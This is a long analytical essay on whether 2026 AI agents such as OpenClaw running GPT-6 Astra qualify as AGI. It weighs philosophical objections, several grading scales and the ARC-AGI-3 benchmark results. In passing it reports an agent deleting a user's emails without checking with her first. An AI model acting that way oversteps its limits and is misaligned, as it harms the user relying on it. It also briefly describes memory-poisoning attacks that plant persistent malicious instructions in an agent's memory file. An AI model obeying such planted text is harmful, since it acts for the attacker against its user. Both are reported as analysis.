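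Another reader asked whether there is any task that computers will never do because they lack intelligence, and the post doesn't name one. Feser's objection is therefore compatible with a machine that does every job in Gubrud's definition, and it bears more on Searle's question about minds than on the dispute over narrow and general systems. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the middle position that LLMs have substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains" but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need.

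Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a related objection on Daily Nous. In principle, a table that listed a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But an LLM cannot be such a table, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, even using only 26 letters and a space, and roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The model has to work out most of its answers somehow. Maudlin is right that the table's size is irrelevant to his conceptual point, but Chen and colleagues are looking for the best explanation and do not claim a proof.

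Maudlin also argues that the best explanation must take account of everything we know, including that engineers built the system. Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence developed this point in an April letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026). He says that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that the statistical optimisation of token prediction is already a sufficient explanation of what LLMs do. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but to recognise it he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

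No computer program could meet that requirement, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People might fail it too, yet if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Prediction describes how developers train a model, but it explains little about how the model solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers "lack a detailed account" of how these abilities emerged.

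Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues more convincingly from the fact that engineers designed the system. They build LLMs to produce the signs we normally take as evidence of thought, so he considers it circular to judge the models by those signs. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, since a model trained on human writing will sound human. It is weaker when the evidence is a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how human it sounds.

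### Two claims from 2023

Others had made similar claims three years earlier. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 could solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* credits them with making explicit the claim that LLMs show a form of general intelligence. That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in Noema. They expected people to eventually regard the models of the time as the first real AGI, much as we now regard ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from the 1940s, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

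Later models made the evidence for level of ability much stronger. GPT-4 could not have won the olympiad medals or produced the new mathematical results that Chen and colleagues cite. The evidence for breadth changed less, because GPT-4 could already attempt nearly every kind of written task, which was the main point of the Noema essay. Anyone who accepts that essay also has to accept that AutoGPT ran on an AGI and still kept losing track of what it was doing. That position is consistent, but it makes being an AGI much less impressive than most people expect.

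### Whose standard?

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth, judged by results and compared with a single person. If we accept that standard, their argument is fairly convincing for intellectual work that fits into a conversation. The main reason for doubt is brittleness, since it is unclear how much depth a model has if rewording a question can make it fail. The verdict also wouldn't depend on OpenClaw, because Chen and colleagues don't count autonomy toward general intelligence.

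Few of their opponents use this standard. Feser and Vannacci want to know what produces the behaviour, and more olympiad medals would not change their minds. Marcus and his co-authors accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations. The definition in Pennachin and Goertzel's book supports this, but Gubrud's older one does so less clearly. Marcus's position is easier to test than Feser's, and he has proposed ten tasks for AI systems to attempt. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The difference matters a great deal to someone who expects an AGI to learn an unfamiliar job, because none of the three tiers requires a system to learn anything new.

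## Two scales for grading generality

Chen and colleagues relied on clear cases because they thought any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. Other researchers have built scales to grade systems. Google DeepMind's scale compares a system with percentiles of skilled adults. A later one, by a large group that includes Gary Marcus, adds up points for ten mental abilities. Neither group designed its scale with OpenClaw in mind, so placing an OpenClaw agent on either one takes some judgement.

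### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance and generality. Performance is roughly the level a system reaches on a task, and generality is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a given level.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
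| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
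| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Competent English writing therefore means writing at least as well as half of the people who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach this standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. It also needs abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, but it doesn't have to do physical work.

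By this standard, the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues rated them Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A September 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously called Virtuoso, but kept the 2023 ratings, so the empty cells in the last column are not evidence about 2026 models.

The scale also helps sort definitions of AGI. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, they were describing what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is closer to Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. People who agree on what a system can do can therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

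The scale is stricter than it looks because it compares systems with skilled adults. Hardly anyone can match the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. A typical person would therefore not reach the Competent level if the list of tasks included much professional work. Chen and colleagues compared LLMs with a single person, so a system could pass their test without reaching Competent on this scale.

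How many tasks count as "most" matters even more. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and like an unskilled person on the other 40%. It is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if "most" means 90%. Morris and colleagues leave the figure open, although they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning, should be compulsory.

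*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines ways of settling claims about AGI, adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels. Any revision is therefore discretionary, and DeepMind builds some of the systems graded on the scale. According to the paper, this is not evidence of a strategic motive behind the Emerging grade.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this scale a valuable starting point but object to treating generality as binary. They argue that it comes in degrees, and that we need to know how general an agent is to forecast its effects. Their own scale has six levels, starting at G.0 for a system that can't do any task.

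| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without carrying the ability over to related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
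| G.5 | Do all human cognitive tasks | None |

The objection is a fair criticism of the table in *Levels of AGI*, but less so of the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be larger or smaller, but then sort every system into one of two columns, narrow or general. So a fully self-driving car is in the same column as a chess computer, though driving takes many more skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* suggested a smaller change, a "Broad" column between the two. It was meant for systems that combine expert skill in some areas with reasonable performance on general tasks, and the first examples were medical.

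Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale adds levels of generality but attaches no percentiles to them, so a reader has to decide how well an agent must do a task to have mastered it. G.3 is also very wide, running from an agent that can handle a few different domains to one that can handle nearly half of all human cognitive tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at this level, even though Claude could operate a browser and carry out much longer jobs, so the scale is probably too coarse to compare two modern agents.

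Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade agents on autonomy, power to affect their surroundings, and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. Claude with tools scores one level higher than ChatGPT on all three, though the two tie on generality. Claude was also the better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But it suggests that a framework can make an agent far more useful without noticeably widening the range of things it can do.

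### Placing an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw can't be graded without a model, so this example uses GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose release in September 2026 prompted the claims of AGI that AGI Society examined. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, this agent is at least G.3, since ChatGPT-3.5 was already G.3. G.4 seems more likely, because a current model can make a serious attempt at most kinds of written work, and OpenClaw lets it carry out much of that work. However, nobody has listed the domains of human thought, so we can't check whether the agent succeeds in a majority of them.

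On DeepMind's scale, the agent is at least Emerging AGI, and it may be Competent. The olympiad medals and doctoral exam results that Chen and colleagues cite are well above the median for skilled adults, and mathematics, one of the main weaknesses of the 2023 chatbots, is now a strength. The best reason to doubt that the agent is Competent concerns its ability to learn and to ask for help. In February, Summer Yue's agent put emails in the trash when it should have checked with her first. But it was running an older model than Astra, and a newer one might behave better.

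Morris and colleagues give testers two rules that conflict here. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. But they can also assume that it has reached the level if it passes most of a broad benchmark, because any failures they haven't found are probably too unusual to matter. Forgetting an instruction halfway through sorting an inbox is not an unusual failure for a personal assistant, so it should count against the Competent grade until someone shows that newer agents have stopped doing it.

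A percentile also assumes that performance is fairly stable. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind introduced a test in November 2026 of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. If a model answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, testers have to decide whether to grade its best, average or worst answer. The average may be good enough for a chatbot, but the worst answer matters more for an agent that can delete files.

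The framework affects the grade as well. Morris and colleagues say that a system may do worse in practice than in theory. They rate DALL-E 2 Expert, for example, but suggest that it may be only Competent when most people use it, because good prompts are hard to write. An OpenClaw agent could similarly drop a level if compaction removes an instruction it was supposed to follow.

OpenClaw fits the DeepMind scheme least well on autonomy, which Morris and colleagues grade on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Their example of level 5, "AI as an Agent", is an autonomous AI-powered personal assistant, which they mark as "not yet unlocked". They expected such assistants to require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, because a fully autonomous system has to act as its user would want without constant oversight, and know when to consult the user. People evidently began using OpenClaw as an autonomous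 assistant before AI had reached that capability.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies eight agent platforms by architecture, security, tools, execution, autonomy and where the software runs. Its autonomy scale goes from L1, where the user orders every action, to L5, where the agent works continuously without oversight. It grades OpenClaw L2/L4. The intended use is L2, where a person approves each action the agent proposes. Users who choose "allow always" put the agent at L4, where it carries out complex goals from start to finish, and a Microsoft assessment cited in the paper found that most users do this. The agent is no more capable at L4 than at L2, since the only change is that its user has stopped checking its actions.

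ASTELD doesn't measure how broad or competent an OpenClaw agent is, and its creators state that it is not a performance benchmark. OpenClaw would keep the same six codes if its owner replaced Astra with a far weaker model. OpenClaw is therefore most fairly rated as Emerging AGI, with a good claim to Competent on short written tasks. Many people run it with the freedom that Morris and colleagues reserved for much better systems.

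### Ten abilities, ten points each

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both range and skill. The tasks cover ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that most major IQ tests now follow. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

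| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing well | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
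| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the test questions are easy for people, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. GPT-5 lost 43 points in total, with the largest loss in long-term memory storage. It also lost seven points for speed and six each for working memory, vision and memory retrieval. For retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but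 far smarter on some specific tasks. This comparison doesn't require a sharp line between narrow and general AI.

These scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues list results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website for the definition. Anyone could score a newer model by hand, because the definition describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, but until someone scores Astra, the 57% is only a grade for a 2025 model. They tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, so it might have scored higher in a setting that made it reason for longer.

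A new test would probably show some improvement in reasoning. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with a card-sorting game. The player has to infer an unstated rule after being told only whether each move was right or wrong. Astra has since done well at unfamiliar games that require a similar skill. But adaptation is worth one point out of a hundred, so even a large improvement would add at most one point to the total.

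### Do memory files count as memory?

The memory tests measure whether a system can recall its earlier experiences. A user might ask for the main conflict in a film the system watched last weekend, the name of someone it met yesterday, or a balance sheet in the format they agreed on earlier in the week. A model with fixed weights can't answer once the information has left its context window, however much it learned in training.

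OpenClaw's memory files could earn some of these points. An agent that saved a grocery list on Tuesday can repeat it word for word on Friday. The files can also hold the gist of a story, a user's preferences and the steps of a procedure. Morris and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI should focus on capabilities, not the processes behind them, which would mean that a right answer counts wherever the agent stored it. It would also be odd to count OpenClaw's tools as part of what an agent can do but exclude its memory files.

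However, Hendrycks and colleagues chose their tests partly to expose missing abilities that a system makes up for with "compensatory strategies", and a notebook looks like a good example of one. A person who can't form new memories may get through the day with a notebook, but we would still say her memory is impaired, because she can't recall what nobody thought to write down. Someone with a normal memory may recall which of last month's customers seemed nervous without having made a note of it. An agent has to decide at the time what will matter later. Its notes are also in words, which suit a grocery list better than a face or the layout of a page, and the tests include both.

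Text files are also easy to tamper with. Li and colleagues describe "memory poisoning", in which an attacker gets a malicious instruction into an OpenClaw agent's memory file, for example through a skill or a web page. OpenClaw reloads the file at every start, so the agent may keep following the instruction after a restart. This is a serious weakness, but it also shows that the files let past events influence later behaviour, which is one of the main functions of long-term memory.

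An OpenClaw agent therefore probably deserves more than zero for memory storage. Its files give it a lasting memory of facts that someone recognised as important. They help much less with improving at a skill through practice, where they are mostly a way of working around the model's fixed weights.

### Learning during use

In their survey of how researchers test agents, Lassiter and Bent separate "learning and adaptation" (improving performance and changing behaviour) from "temporal coherence" (staying consistent across memory, context and intent). A note about a client's address helps an agent stay consistent but doesn't make it better at writing to clients.

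Agents can also store some learning in files. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, an agent practised tasks, rewrote its own skill files and then completed more tasks, with no change to its weights. This is closer to learning than storing an address is, because the agent's performance improved. The method works best when people can put the lesson into words. A cook can write down that a sauce needs ten more minutes, but not everything she has learned by kneading dough. It is unclear how much of office work depends on lessons that people can write down.

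Hermes, a rival to OpenClaw, is a personal agent that runs on a server and combines memory across sessions with a built-in learning loop, according to Li and colleagues. But none of the six ASTELD axes covers whether a platform learns. Hermes and OpenClaw get the same codes for architecture and execution, and their other codes differ for reasons such as security and where they run. A buyer therefore can't tell from the classification whether Hermes improves with use, which may be the most interesting difference between the two.

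Changing the weights would be closer to what happens in a brain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention 2022 work by Zelikman and colleagues, who improved language models' reasoning by training them further on reasoning that had led to success. An agent could in principle be trained on its day's work in the same way, but someone would have to decide which experiences were worth learning from, and further training often makes a model worse at old tasks. A company would also need to keep separate weights for every user or mix what the model learned from all of them, which would raise privacy problems.

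Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that adding memory lets an agent pursue more complex goals, because it can carry out a plan over a longer period, but they don't list it as a gain in generality. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage as a tenth of general intelligence. Better memory files would therefore make an OpenClaw agent more general on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability scale, but might not change its level of generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

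### An average or a weakest link

The zero for memory storage cost GPT-5 only ten points because Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking an average. Imagine a system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth:

(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%

This system would seem almost finished, even if the missing ability were reasoning.

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that strengths should not make up for weaknesses in this way, because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and a complex system is often limited by its weakest part. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The system that scored 90% has a zero among its ten scores, so its geometric mean is 0%.

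That seems too severe. If the system scored 1% on its weakest ability instead of zero, its average would rise only from 90% to 90.1%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 63%. Fourati avoids choosing a single rule by using a whole family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1.

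| | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. He reports a geometric mean of 16%, although it should be zero because GPT-5 has a zero among its scores. The difference arises because he replaces every zero with one-millionth so that the formula works for negative values of p. The tenth root of one-millionth is about 0.25, which is large enough to produce the 16%. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have lowered the result to about 8%. The final score depends much less on this choice, and would be about 38% for the imaginary system with nine perfect abilities.

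As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on another difficult test. This is weak evidence, because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the test. With easier puzzles, the average of 58% might have been the closer match.

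Some people also lack one of the ten abilities. A profoundly deaf woman would score close to zero on auditory processing, and therefore on the geometric mean, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Henry Molaison is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he still did well on intelligence tests. He also needed care for the rest of his life, which supports Fourati's point that one severe weakness can limit everything else a system does, but not Fourati's stronger claim that a system with no long-term memory can't be general.

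*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a milder correction that keeps the average but gives more weight to the abilities most central to human intelligence. In its illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14%, memory storage for 7% and speed for 6%. With these weights, the same test results give GPT-5 about 64% and GPT-4 about 30%. The paper presents the weights as one defensible choice among several and recommends that laboratories publish both the equal-weight and reweighted scores. That is sensible, since GPT-5 can score anywhere from 0% to 64% depending on how one combines the same ten results.

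The method also determines how much it matters whether OpenClaw's files count as memory. Fourati simulates a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage, or three of the ten points. If the files gave GPT-5 the same memory storage score, its average under the published scores would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

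### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind followed *Levels of AGI* with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026, and three of the new paper's thirteen authors had worked on both. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they describe what AI systems can do in terms of human cognitive abilities, drawing on decades of research in psychology and neuroscience. They present their framework as a starting point, but it could supply some of what *Levels of AGI* lacked, since a percentile means little until testers know which abilities to measure.

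Morris and colleagues had already warned that tests designed for people may not suit machines. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so a short test can show a lot about how someone will handle other mental work. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Success on one test is therefore a much poorer guide to a model's other abilities than to a person's.

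Morris and colleagues also wanted tests to resemble tasks that people value in real life. One such test for an OpenClaw agent would be to have it manage someone's email for a month. The tester would correct its mistakes in the first week, then count how many of them it repeated in the fourth.

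## Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns something new. It puts the system in a small video game without instructions and counts the moves the system takes to win. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

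### Intelligence as efficient learning

The benchmark is based on François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knows at the start (its priors), how much practice or data it gets (its experience), and how much the new tasks differ from what it has already met. Suppose two people who know the same card games learn a new one and end up playing equally well, but one needs ten hands to get there and the other needs two hundred. Chollet would consider the first more intelligent in this respect. Chen and colleagues would see no difference between them, because they count only the level someone reaches.

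This is why Chollet treats a high score on a familiar task as weak evidence of intelligence. The score may come more from built-in knowledge or training data than from efficient learning. For example, Deep Blue's chess victories don't show that it could have learned draughts.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right, since an old judge who is slow to learn new software may still be very intelligent about the law.

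Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a program can't solve them by memorising answers.

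That protection has weakened. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the numbers that ARC puzzles assign to colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither this code nor ARC. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores show great skill at ARC puzzles, but it is hard to know how unfamiliar the puzzles were to the model.

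### What a player sees

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A model receives the grid as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

Players aren't told what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. The prompt at launch told the model only that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The designers also left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The games draw on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist when covered, that things bounce and that some objects pursue goals. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover how each behaves by acting and watching what happens.

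The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a player can restart a level at any time, but the restart counts as an action.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation has published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its prize competition. According to *Schema* (2026), neither hidden set is available for general academic use. Results on the public games are weak evidence of learning, since anyone can study those games in advance. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves that people had made.

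This affects the only ARC result that bears OpenClaw's name. In *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, falcor84 pointed out an OpenClaw entry at the top of a list on the foundation's website. Entrants to that list report their own scores on the public games, and the foundation doesn't normally verify them.

### How the scoring works

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on candidate games. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with no instructions and usually no more than about 20 minutes.

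The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. If five people finished, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

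The score for a level is:

(h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. Suppose people typically finish a level in 20 actions. A system that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so one that finishes just before the cutoff scores about 4%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost nothing. A solution that takes fewer actions than the human baseline can score above 100% on a level. The foundation's explanation gives a maximum of 115%, but its printed formula would allow 132%.

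Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the fifth contributes five fifteenths. A system that scores 100% on the first two levels and 25% on the third, then gets stuck, receives:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 25%

The foundation caps each game's score so that speed on early levels can't make up for levels the system never finished. It then averages the scores over all the games.

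A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level at a respectable pace, which most people don't do. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low human figure, but an average well below 100% follows from the scoring. Someone who finishes every level but takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline scores only about half.

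### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores below are for the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official harness | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official harness, new prompt | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official harness | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
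| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The launch figure comes from the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, where Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models all scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Opus 5's score jumped to 30.16% in July. The Decoder reports that the model translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers hadn't seen a model do before. The foundation had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort, so 30.16% may not have been the best it could do.

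Testing conditions also changed over the year. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread by ARC Prize, announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward in their replies. ARC Prize kept the six earlier models' scores because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt probably explains little of the later progress, because Opus 4.8 apparently used it and still scored only 1.5%. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run cost more. If the limit cut short any earlier model's games, Astra had an advantage.

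These still seem to be the latest relevant results. EconoTimes (2026) reported the same two figures for Astra on 28 October. Newer models have since overtaken one another on general rankings, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but neither of these two appears to have a published ARC-AGI-3 score.

### What the adapter preserves

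After every move, the harness sends the model a new request. OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before they reply, and in July OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded this reasoning each time. The model still had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not to the reasoning behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most.

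OpenAI tried keeping the private reasoning and replacing the deletions with compaction, the kind of summarising that OpenClaw also uses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves OpenAI's private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and uses compaction in long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

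| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Each score comes from a single run, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% probably means very little, but the difference between the two harnesses is far too large to be noise. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness, where much of the model's reasoning may have repeated earlier work, but made almost no difference with the adapter. Even with no reasoning (the bottom row), the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain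 there presumably came from better handling of the game's history.

### Does the higher score belong to the model?

The adapter contains no strategies for the games. It uses general features that OpenAI trains its models to use and offers to any developer through its API. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test, and human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. Nobody would test a person by erasing her memory after every move and giving her notes. ARC Prize also expected the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of commercial models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If that reasoning now counts as part of the model, remembering it arguably should too.

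TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* disagrees, arguing that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, while OpenAI is selling a model. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs. The model only has to write down what it will need later. Astra had the chance to do this and still lost more than a third of the marks. Choosing what to write down is a real ability that OpenClaw agents also need.

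The Standard score is also the right one for comparing companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% without the adapter's features, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Many reports compared it with Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. In reply to OpenAI's complaint, the foundation told The Decoder that it had always aimed to keep companies' special settings out.

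A harness can account for most of a score. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses measure their designers' ingenuity as much as the model's. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. That result is weaker evidence of Opus 5's own ability if Nvidia's engineers put game strategies into the harness.

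The Provider Adapter is different because its features work without any knowledge of the games. Those features also aren't enough by themselves to produce a high score, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help. That comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones, and it isn't clear which set is harder. The foundation described the public games as easier in April but as harder in its later testing policy. Still, a gap of about 60 points suggests that the new model mattered at least as much as the adapter.

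Astra therefore scored 99.9% with the help of a general-purpose memory. That score is the better guide to what Astra can do as an agent, because every serious agent framework has some way to keep a long task going. It doesn't show whether OpenClaw's method would work as well as OpenAI's, and the Standard results suggest that a poor method could waste much of the model's ability.

### How much learning did Astra show?

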